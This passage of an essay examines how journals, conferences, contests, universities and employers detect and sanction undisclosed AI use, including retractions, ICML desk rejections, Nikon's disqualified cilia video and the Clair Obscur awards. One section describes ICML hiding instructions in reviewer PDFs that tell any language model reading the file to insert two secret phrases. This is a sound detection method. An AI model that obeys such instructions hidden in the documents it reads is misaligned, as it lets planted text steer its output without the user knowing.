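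Few editors could repeat this investigation. The committee had the Claude logs because Schnell used his employer's account, and it never got the logs from his personal accounts. Authors can easily hide their AI use by keeping it on a personal account, and a journal has no right to inspect either kind of account. Still, the logs were far better evidence than a detector score. Pangram could only classify the wording, while the logs recorded who had fixed the code and made the figures, which matters more to a reader of a chemistry paper.

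The case also shows how much the sanction can depend on who the author is. In the earlier example, the worst outcome was losing one paper, worth 100 points. Schnell lost a post worth many papers, partly because he oversaw a university where students must acknowledge generative AI in their coursework, and partly because of the column's subject. He was also much more likely to be found out than most authors, since journalists rarely test everything an ordinary chemist has written.

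### Other opinion columns

Newspapers handled similar columns very differently that month. The investor Stanley Druckenmiller published a piece in *The Wall Street Journal* that Pangram also scored at 100%, and said afterwards, "I write everything using AI now". The paper's opinion editor, Paul Gigot, defended the column, saying that what matters is whether the argument is the author's own and whether the author has the standing to make it. Schnell's column, which he also described as his own thinking, might well have passed the same test, so the two cases differ mostly in the newspapers' rules and in what the writers said when asked.

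The *Financial Times* prohibits AI in the writing process. Albergotti reports that when readers questioned a guest column in August, the paper conceded that AI had been used to shorten it and added a note to the article. The paper treated this breach of its ban as something to correct. A note seems proportionate if the writer made the argument and AI only shortened it, because it gives readers the one fact they were missing.

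Pangram also flagged a guest essay in *The New York Times*, which bans the use of AI to draft such essays. The writer didn't respond to Semafor, and the newspaper didn't comment on the result. It would be unfair to class the essay as a breach because the only evidence is Pangram's score, with no admission, log or draft to support it. Pangram's makers put its false positive rate at 0.01%, which would mean practically no mistakes in 310 columns. If the rate were 0.6%, the highest consistent with Epoch AI's test, one or two of the columns could have been flagged by mistake.

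### Retractions for silence and retractions for false content

Journal cases often begin with a phrase that the authors forgot to delete. The table compares four works that publishers withdrew.

| Work | What readers noticed | Had the authors disclosed AI use? | Publisher's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics paper, *Physica Scripta*, 2023 | The words "Regenerate response", copied from a ChatGPT button | No | Undisclosed use of ChatGPT |
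| Case report on an infant, *Radiology Case Reports*, 2024 | A chatbot's apology that it had no patient data | No | No informed consent for the patient |
| Review article on stem cells, *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology*, 2024 | A nonsensical diagram of a rat with gibberish labels | Yes, for the images | The article fell below scientific standards |
| *Mastering Machine Learning*, a Springer Nature textbook, 2025 | Citations of works that don't exist | No | References that the publisher couldn't verify |

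Only the physics paper was retracted for non-disclosure alone. Its authors confirmed to IOP Publishing that they had used ChatGPT to help draft the manuscript, and IOP retracted the paper because they had not declared this at submission. IOP's head of research integrity, quoted in *Nature*, called it a breach of ethical policies. It is also a breach in the narrow sense used here. The authors left out a required statement but admitted the use when asked, and IOP didn't say that any result was wrong.

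Elsevier, which publishes *Radiology Case Reports*, treated undisclosed AI use less severely than the publisher that retracted a paper for much the same omission. Elsevier removed the case report because the authors had not obtained proper consent. In its notice, it said the undisclosed AI use also breached policy but was not the reason for the removal. COPE's later guidelines would have allowed either publisher to retract.

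The physics retraction looks harsh, because a correction that added the missing statement would have told readers everything the retraction did.

 

Disclosing AI use doesn't protect a bad paper from retraction. One article, which included a diagram of a rat, credited its images to the generator Midjourney. It had broken no disclosure rule, but the journal still retracted it within days. A reviewer who read the credit and then looked at the diagram could have stopped its publication.

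The textbook belongs higher on the scale. Retraction Watch checked 18 of its 46 references and found that two thirds of them either didn't exist or had substantial errors. A reference is a claim that a source exists and supports the text, so an invented one misrepresents the evidence, whether a person or an AI made it up. When Retraction Watch asked about AI, the author neither admitted nor denied using it, replying that it is hard to determine reliably whether a text is AI-generated. That answer doesn't prove that the author knew the references were false, so the case falls short of fraud.

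Most papers with such traces probably never get any notice. Alex Glynn, who calls nondisclosure a lie, analysed 500 suspected examples in 2024 and found that publishers had corrected only a tiny minority. In some other cases, the publisher has deleted the telltale phrase without telling readers. This is the worst response because it removes the evidence and leaves the AI use undisclosed.

### Desk rejections at ICLR and ICML

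Conferences can act faster than journals because they can reject a paper before publication. ICLR 2026 rejected papers whenever its staff confirmed an invented reference, and these are among its 779 desk rejections for all kinds of violations. Like the textbook, they are cases of misrepresentation. The conference didn't have to find out whether the authors had meant to deceive anyone, or even whether they had used AI.

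ICML's 2026 action had a different basis, because it punished people for breaking an agreement about how they would review other people's papers. According to Kim and colleagues, reviewers stated whether they preferred a ban on language models or a policy allowing limited help, or would accept either, before the conference assigned them to one. Authors who insisted on AI-free reviews of their own paper also had to be willing to review without AI. The review website then displayed each reviewer's policy, with a reminder on every assigned paper, so hardly anyone could have overlooked it.

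To catch violations, the organisers hid instructions in the PDFs that went to reviewers under the ban. The instructions told any language model given the file to include in its answer two phrases drawn at random from about 170,000. Software searched the reviews for these phrases. People then checked every match by hand, in case a reviewer had noticed the hidden text and mentioned it.

The organisers designed the test so that the chance of even one false match in roughly 53,000 reviews was about 1 in 10,000. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human work could have produced up to 530 false accusations on the same reviews. The hidden phrases also showed that someone had given the paper to a language model, which the policy prohibited. A detector would have flagged some people who had only used a permitted grammar checker.

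ICML found that 398 reviewers who were also authors had violated the ban, and it desk-rejected 497 of their submissions. The phrases also appeared in 2.9% of reviews under the permissive policy, but ICML took no action on these because the reviewers were allowed to upload papers.

An AI-use statement would not have helped the 398 reviewers, because the policy they broke banned AI use. Their conduct also comes close to misrepresentation, since submitting a review under a no-AI policy implies that no AI was used. Fraud would be harder to show. A promise is fraudulent if the person never meant to keep it, and some of these reviewers may have intended to comply but run out of time. In the survey after the conference, reviewers who admitted breaking the rules often mentioned their workload and uncertainty about the limits, though the survey excluded those whom ICML had caught.

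The desk-rejected papers were not themselves under suspicion, and many presumably had coauthors who had followed the rules. Those coauthors have reason to feel wronged, though the organisers had few other penalties that would matter to a reviewer.

The test also missed most violations. Reviewers wrote about five reviews each, so around 10,000 people must have worked under the ban, and the 398 caught were about 4% of them. Yet 22.5% of survey respondents who were under the ban admitted using a language model. These figures suggest that ICML caught roughly one violator in seven. About a quarter of submissions were accepted, so the 398 lost about a third of an accepted paper each, on average. On the point scale of the earlier example, the sanction is 33 points and the expected loss is about 5. That may not outweigh the hours a chatbot saves on five reviews.

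The reviewers ICML did catch had probably been careless. Anyone who reads a review before submitting it should notice two odd phrases, just as anyone who looks up a reference should notice that it was invented. So both conferences mainly punished people who hadn't checked the AI's output, and a reviewer who used a model and then rewrote its answer was fairly safe.

### An accusation that the author could answer

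Accusations of undisclosed use can also be wrong. In *Nature* in 2024, the ecologist Elizabeth Wolkovich described how a peer reviewer had dismissed her manuscript as obviously the work of ChatGPT. The editor also found the style unusual. Wolkovich had written the text without AI, and she had a dated record of its development because she kept it under version control, a system programmers use to record changes to files.

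The reviewer's only evidence was an impression of the style. If the journal had a disclosure rule, Wolkovich had nothing to disclose, and a statement that no AI was used would hardly have persuaded a reviewer who already believed it was. The drafts could settle the question, as the chat logs did at Dartmouth, but most researchers don't save every change they make.

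## Cases in competitions, admissions and hiring

Most documented cases of AI use outside research involve prizes, because contest organisers make their decisions and the winning work public, while universities and employers judge applicants in private. The table covers five prizes and one university application. Two of the six cases are from 2023.

| Case | Rule | Who raised the matter | Finding | Sanction | Answer |
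|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikon Small World in Motion, 2026 | No AI-generated videos | Specialists on social media | Broke the rule on generative AI | Lost first prize | AI only made recorded features easier to see |
| Hohhot photography contest, 2026 | Original photographs | Internet users | AI-generated | Lost first prize and all honours | None reported |
| Dongguan calligraphy contest, 2026 | No AI rule reported | Internet users | AI-generated | Lost second prize | None reported |
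| Indie Game Awards, 2025 | No generative AI in development | Players, then the studio itself | Ineligible | Lost two prizes | AI textures were placeholders, soon removed |
| Sony World Photography Awards, 2023 | Experimental methods welcome | The entrant | No breach at first | None, as he refused the prize | He had entered as a test |
| Technical University of Munich, 2023 | Essay written without outside help | The university's examiners | AI wrote part of the essay | Exclusion from the selection process | The applicant contested it in court |

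### The airway video

In September 2026, Ning Xu, an optical engineer at Tsinghua University in China, won first prize in Nikon's Small World in Motion contest, which is for films taken through a microscope. The prize is worth $3,000, according to Nikon. The winning video showed beating cilia, the tiny hairs that line the airways. According to the caption, the cilia came from a child with primary ciliary dyskinesia (PCD), a rare disease in which they don't move properly.

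Robert Hirst, who leads the science at a British centre for diagnosing PCD, was among the first to object publicly. *Nikon disqualifies scientific photography contest winner over generative AI use* (2026) reports that Hirst, who has examined patients' cilia for 20 years, said those in the video "look nothing like those from PCD patients". Other researchers pointed out that structures in the video appeared from nowhere and vanished again. TechSpot's *Nikon photography contest winner loses title* (2026) reports that a PhD student found what looked like an AI generator's watermark in the source image, and that two former judges of the contest also had doubts.

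The watermark, if it was one, is good evidence that an AI tool handled the image, but it can't show whether the tool invented the cilia or only coloured in what the microscope had recorded. Xu admitted to something like the latter. In a LinkedIn post he later deleted, he wrote that he had used AI after recording, to distinguish and visualise features in greyscale images. He denied that it had generated the video, the cilia or their movement.

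Nikon at first agreed with him. *Nikon Disqualifies Winning Video Over AI Use After Weeks of Controversy* (Khedkar, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that AI had enhanced microscope data, which the rules allowed, and had not generated an image from scratch. After more criticism, Nikon changed the caption to call the video a rendition and promised to look again. The review was under way by 1 October, according to TechRadar's *Nikon says it's 'carefully re-reviewing' prize-winning microscope video amid AI allegations*.

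A week later, a group of cilia researchers, microscopists and patient organisations began collecting signatures for an open letter. Writing for the group in *Please sign and share*, Mill (2026) explains that the rules forbid AI-generated videos and allow Nikon to ask for the original, but that outsiders still hadn't been able to examine the greyscale recording three weeks after the prize. The group wanted Nikon to release the recording, correct the caption, publish the result of the review and set clear rules on AI for future contests. It also wanted Nikon to withdraw the award if the recording didn't support what the video showed.

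They meant to send the letter on 13 October, but Nikon made its decision on the 9th. Nikon said in its statement that the video did not comply with the rules on generative AI, and published a new ranking with a film of a roundworm and a single-celled organism in first place. It added that the decision was only about the video's eligibility, not the entrant's "professional reputation, scientific contributions, or intent".

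That finding is narrower than many headlines suggested. Nikon did not say that AI had made the whole video or identify which part had broken the rule, and it declined to describe its checks to Khedkar. Xu may have sincerely believed that he was within the rules, especially as the organiser had said so. He maintained this throughout and cooperated with the investigation.

The reversal probably had more to do with how Nikon defined "enhancement" than with any new fact about the cilia. According to Mill, Xu had said that the regions beneath the cilia were "rendered" from the greyscale recording. The video was eligible if enhancement includes filling in cell bodies that the microscope showed only faintly, but if it excludes any detail that the microscope didn't record, the video was ineligible on Xu's own account, whatever the truth about the cilia. World Press Photo takes the stricter view in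 barring AI enlarging tools.

Banning AI altogether would hardly solve this, because microscopists already rely on it, Mill notes, to remove noise, separate overlapping signals and reconstruct images. A better rule would require finalists to submit the original recording, as World Press Photo does, and to state what software had added to it. Nikon had the power to ask for the original. If it had let a PCD specialist compare the two versions in August, the dispute might have ended before news outlets around the world shared the video.

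### Two Chinese prizes in one week

Detecting AI use in the Hohhot and Dongguan cases required no specialists. Hohhot, a city in northern China, held a photography contest every two months. The winning picture in the summer of 2026 showed three sanitation workers laughing on a bench, and internet users noticed that the writing on two of their vests was gibberish. On 14 July the organiser, the city's federation of literary and art circles, confirmed that the image was AI-generated. It revoked the prize, deleted the work from the official record and suspended the contest, according to Global Times' *First-prize winner in city photography contest disqualified* (2026).

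The federation also admitted shortcomings in its oversight and judging standards and said it would deal with those responsible. Few organisers are this frank. The admission was fair, since anyone who read the vests could have seen the problem, and the judges presumably had more time to notice it than most people who saw the picture online.

The next day, people questioned a calligraphy work that had won second prize in Dongguan, in the south. Its characters were oddly uniform and its punctuation marks were all identical. A member of the organisers' staff told the news site ThePaper.cn that they had confirmed the work was AI-generated and removed it from the list of winners, according to Li (2026) in *AI entries stripped of contest prizes as organizers improve screening*. Li does not report any admission of weak judging by the Dongguan organisers.

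Neither organiser is reported to have explained how it confirmed the use of AI. This matters little in the Hohhot case, because gibberish on a vest is hard to explain without AI. The clues in the Dongguan case are weaker evidence, because an ordinary computer font also repeats its punctuation marks exactly. But a work set in a font isn't handwritten calligraphy either, so the entrant could have lost the prize without anyone establishing which software produced it.

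Bu Xiting of the China Cultural Industry Association told Li that organisers are responsible for checking entries but can't be expected to identify every AI work. Bu recommends that contests require entrants to declare their work authentic and set up a way to report and review suspicious entries. A reporting channel would at least have let internet users send their doubts to the organisers before the organisers faced a public scandal. The value of a declaration is harder to assess, but the Indie Game Awards did have one.

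### What the game studio had declared

On 18 December 2025, the Indie Game Awards gave Game of the Year and best debut to *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, by the French studio Sandfall Interactive. The organisers withdrew both prizes within three days. They said that a studio representative had agreed when submitting the game that "no gen AI was used" in its development, but that Sandfall had confirmed on the day of the ceremony that gen AI had been used. The GamesRadar+ article *Clair Obscur* reproduces their statement.

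Most of this had been public for months. Players spotted a billboard with garbled text within days of the game's release in April, and the studio replaced it. PC Gamer's *Indie Game Awards pulls two awards from Clair Obscur* reports that the patch notes called it a "placeholder texture". In June, a co-founder told the Spanish newspaper *El País* that the studio used some AI, "but not much". The newspaper later updated the article to say that nothing in the game was made with generative AI.

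Sandfall said some developers had briefly tried AI tools to make temporary textures and had missed a few of those textures during quality checks. The director later said humans made everything in the game and the team had disliked the results of its AI experiment, as GamesRadar+'s *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33 director admits Sandfall "tried" AI* reports.

Even if all of this is true, the declaration was false, because it covered the game's development and the studio admits using generative AI during that time. So it was a misrepresentation as well as a breach. Whether it was also a lie depends on who made the declaration and what they knew. A representative who handles award entries may never have heard of a 2022 experiment with placeholders, or may have thought the question was about the finished game. The organisers didn't accuse anyone of lying, and they called *Clair Obscur* "a wonderful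 game" when they disqualified it.

The outcome depended largely on the threshold. Steam's current rule covers only content that players see or hear, so the corrected version of the game would probably need no AI label there. The Indie Game Awards disqualified the game over a texture that nobody was meant to see. Many studios could break that rule without realising it, because someone on the team has probably tried an image generator.

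The organisers apparently had no procedure for checking declarations, according to heise online's *Clair Obscur*. An internet search for the game's name and "AI" would probably have been enough to raise the question before the vote. Once the question came up, the declaration made the decision easy because the organisers only had to compare two statements by the same studio. They didn't need a detector or an expert, and they didn't have to decide how much AI is too much.

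Losing the prizes can't have done the studio much damage. The game sold more than three million copies in 33 days and won ten prizes at the much larger Game Awards, according to GamesBeat's *Clair Obscur*. The new Game of the Year, *Blue Prince*, immediately faced rumours that its makers had used generative AI too, which its publisher denied. That denial was about as easy to check as Sandfall's original declaration. (The organisers withdrew a third prize from a different developer at the same time, reportedly over the company that sold the game and not over AI.)

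### The photographer who told the organisers

The German photographer Boris Eldagsen won the creative category of the open competition at the 2023 Sony World Photography Awards with an AI-generated image that looked like an old portrait of two women. According to the organisers, he told them before they announced the result that he had created the picture together with AI, and they let the prize stand because the category welcomed experimental methods. He refused the prize at the ceremony in April and said he had entered to find out whether competitions were prepared for AI images.

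The organisers then accused Eldagsen of deliberately trying to mislead them, which in their view invalidated the assurances he had given on entry. None of the other prize organisers came as close to alleging fraud, yet Eldagsen was the only entrant who had revealed the AI use himself. The accusation had some basis, because he had admitted to testing the organisers. But he gained nothing from the test, and other entrants watching the episode would have seen little reason to come forward.

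An earlier winner had disclosed AI use on the entry itself. Jason Allen won a prize for digital art at the 2022 Colorado State Fair with a picture submitted under the name "Jason M. Allen via Midjourney". The two judges didn't know that Midjourney was an image generator, so they didn't learn from the disclosure that he had used AI. Both said later that they would have given him the prize anyway, and he kept it. Requiring entrants to describe what the software had done would have worked better than requiring only its name.

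Separate categories for AI work can also be misled, by people who enter human work as AI work. In 2024 the photographer Miles Astray entered a real photograph of a flamingo in the AI category of the 1839 Awards, won third place and the public vote, and then revealed that the photograph was real. The organisers disqualified him. Like other contests, they had little means of checking whether AI had made a picture.

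### A short story without a verdict

The Commonwealth Short Story Prize, for unpublished fiction from Commonwealth countries, pays £2,500 to each of five regional winners and £5,000 to the overall winner. On 12 May 2026 the British magazine *Granta* published the regional winners' stories. Within days, the style of "The Serpent in the Grove", by Jamir Nazir of Trinidad and Tobago, led readers to suspect that AI had written it. One called it the first ChatGPT story to win a prestigious literary prize, according to *Literary prizewinners are facing AI allegations. It feels like the new normal* (2026).

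*Granta* put the story through the chatbot Claude, whose output described it as "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". Sigrid Rausing, the magazine's publisher, said that the judges might have rewarded AI plagiarism, but that "we don't yet know, and perhaps we never will know". Nazir insists the story is his own work, and the Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, was still standing by him in early June, according to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026).

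Claude's verdict should count for very little. A general chatbot has no measured false positive rate as a detector, and its "almost certainly" may not correspond to any particular probability. Even if the verdict were right, "not unaided" could mean that someone had used a grammar tool. The readers' impressions of the style are also weak evidence. Dated drafts like Elizabeth Wolkovich's would be much better evidence, for or against the author.

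The Foundation was therefore right not to withdraw the prize on this evidence. But readers' suspicion can stay with an author for years if no one can settle the matter. Prize organizers would spare honest winners much of this suspicion, with little extra reading, if they told entrants in advance to keep their drafts and asked the five regional winners for them before announcing the result.

### An essay in court in Munich

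A lawsuit can make a private admissions decision public, because courts have to give reasons. The Technical University of Munich required applicants to one of its master's programmes to submit an essay and confirm that they had written it independently and without outside help. In 2023 it excluded an applicant because it believed AI had written part of the essay. The applicant asked Munich's administrative court for provisional admission, and the court refused that November.

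The university had run the essay through detection software, but the court relied mainly on the university's examiners. They found the essay unusually polished and well structured compared with other applicants' essays, and far better than one the same person had submitted the year before. The court treated this as prima facie evidence, which in German law means that the facts typically point to one explanation. The applicant then had to show a serious possibility that something else had happened, and could not.

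The comparison with the earlier essay is the strongest evidence here, much like the comparison with the Dartmouth provost's older work. But people improve in a year, particularly if they failed once and practised for a second attempt. The comparison with other applicants is weaker. Admissions staff in Isley and colleagues' study often misjudged which essays were AI-written, so an examiner who is sure that a text is too good for a student can easily be wrong.

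Applicants had to confirm that they had worked without any outside help, so an essay written largely by a friend or a paid ghostwriter would also have broken the rule. This made the university's position easier to defend than it looks, because the examiners could have been wrong about the software and still right that the applicant hadn't written the text alone. If the rule had only required applicants to disclose AI use, the university would have had to prove AI use specifically.

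This was also a decision on provisional relief, which courts make quickly and without hearing all the evidence. It shows what one court accepted as enough to keep someone out of a programme temporarily, but it is a poor guide to how such disputes will generally end.

A year later, a federal court in Massachusetts considered better evidence in a school discipline case. A pupil at Hingham High School had used AI on a history project intended for a national student contest. The school gave him a poor mark and a Saturday detention, and his parents sued, partly because they feared the penalty would hurt his college applications. They argued that the school's handbook had no rule against AI. But the text cited books that don't exist, and the file's revision history showed far less working time than his classmates had needed. In November 2024 the court refused, for the time being, to order the school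 to change his record. It thought the school had reasonably concluded that he had passed off AI text as his own, which was dishonest with or without a specific rule on AI.

The Common App is an American college application form that more than 1,000 colleges accept. Its definition of application fraud includes intentionally presenting the substantive output of an AI system as one's own work. It is hard to know how often colleges have rejected applicants on this ground, because they rarely give reasons for rejections.

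### Why job offers vanish quietly

The best-known hiring case became public only because the candidate publicised it. In early 2025 Chungin "Roy" Lee, a student at Columbia University, posted a video of himself in an online interview for an Amazon internship, using an AI tool he had helped build. *New York* magazine reported that Amazon offered him the internship and that he turned it down. Amazon didn't comment on his case, but told CNBC that, where applicable, it has candidates acknowledge that they won't use unauthorised tools in interviews.

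If Lee gave that acknowledgment, he broke a promise in order to get a job offer, which would be close to the ordinary meaning of fraud. But no employer found that he did. The only documented sanctions came from Columbia, which first put him on probation for advertising a cheating tool. According to other reports, companies withdrew their offers after the video appeared, so the case isn't a clear example of an offer withdrawn over AI use.

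Clear public examples of withdrawn offers are hard to find, but this is weak evidence of how often employers withdraw them. A private employer can usually reject an applicant without giving a reason, so it does not have to prove that the applicant used AI. Giving the reason also carries some risk, because an applicant accused of cheating may dispute it, complain of discrimination if the evidence was an accent or an awkward pause, or sue if the accusation reaches other employers. Applicants who did use AI have no wish to publicise it, and those who didn't may never learn that anyone suspected them.

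The silence is worst for applicants in the second group. A wrongly accused author can appeal to an editor, and Xu could respond to Nikon in public, but an applicant who receives a standard rejection isn't told of any accusation to answer. Candidates for Australian government jobs should get a chance to respond, but the record would normally stay in a personnel file.

Employers can also respond to AI use by changing how they test candidates. Google's chief executive said in 2025 that the company was bringing back at least one in-person interview. An employer that does this may never need to find out whether a particular candidate used AI in an earlier round, in which case there is no breach to report.

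### Who noticed, and what they found

Outsiders were the first to raise doubts about the Nikon, Hohhot, Dongguan and Commonwealth winners and about the textures in *Clair Obscur*. Eldagsen and Astray came forward themselves. The judges in these contests never publicly caught the problem before choosing a winner.

The known cases are mostly ones that judges missed, because nobody outside hears about it when a contest removes an entry before the final round. They are therefore poor evidence that judges rarely catch AI entries. The opposite pattern in Munich and Hingham has a similar cause, since only the examiners and the teacher saw the work and could object to it.

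Outsiders have advantages over a judging panel, because there are far more of them and some will happen to know what the cilia of a sick child look like. But they mostly see winners, so they will probably miss an AI entry that takes an honest entrant's place on the shortlist and then loses. They also can't demand the original file, so organisers still have to do that.

None of the organisers who withdrew a prize is reported to have found fraud. Nikon explicitly declined to judge intent, the Indie Game Awards compared a declaration with a later admission, and the Chinese organisers confirmed how a picture and a piece of calligraphy had been made. This restraint makes sense because a finding of fraud requires evidence of what the entrant knew, and organisers have no power to obtain emails or chat logs. They can decide eligibility by examining the work and its files.

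But disqualification alone is a weak deterrent. Suppose an entrant can win a $3,000 prize only by breaking the rule. If the organisers catch nine in ten such winners and only take back the prize, breaking the rule still gains the entrant $300 on average, because a disqualified winner ends up no poorer than an honest loser. The prospect of public embarrassment may be enough to deter entrants, but the embarrassment is just as bad for those who misunderstood an unclear rule. A contest could ask a specific question on the entry form about what AI did, and reserve a harsher sanction, such as exclusion for several years, for entrants who knowingly answer it falsely.
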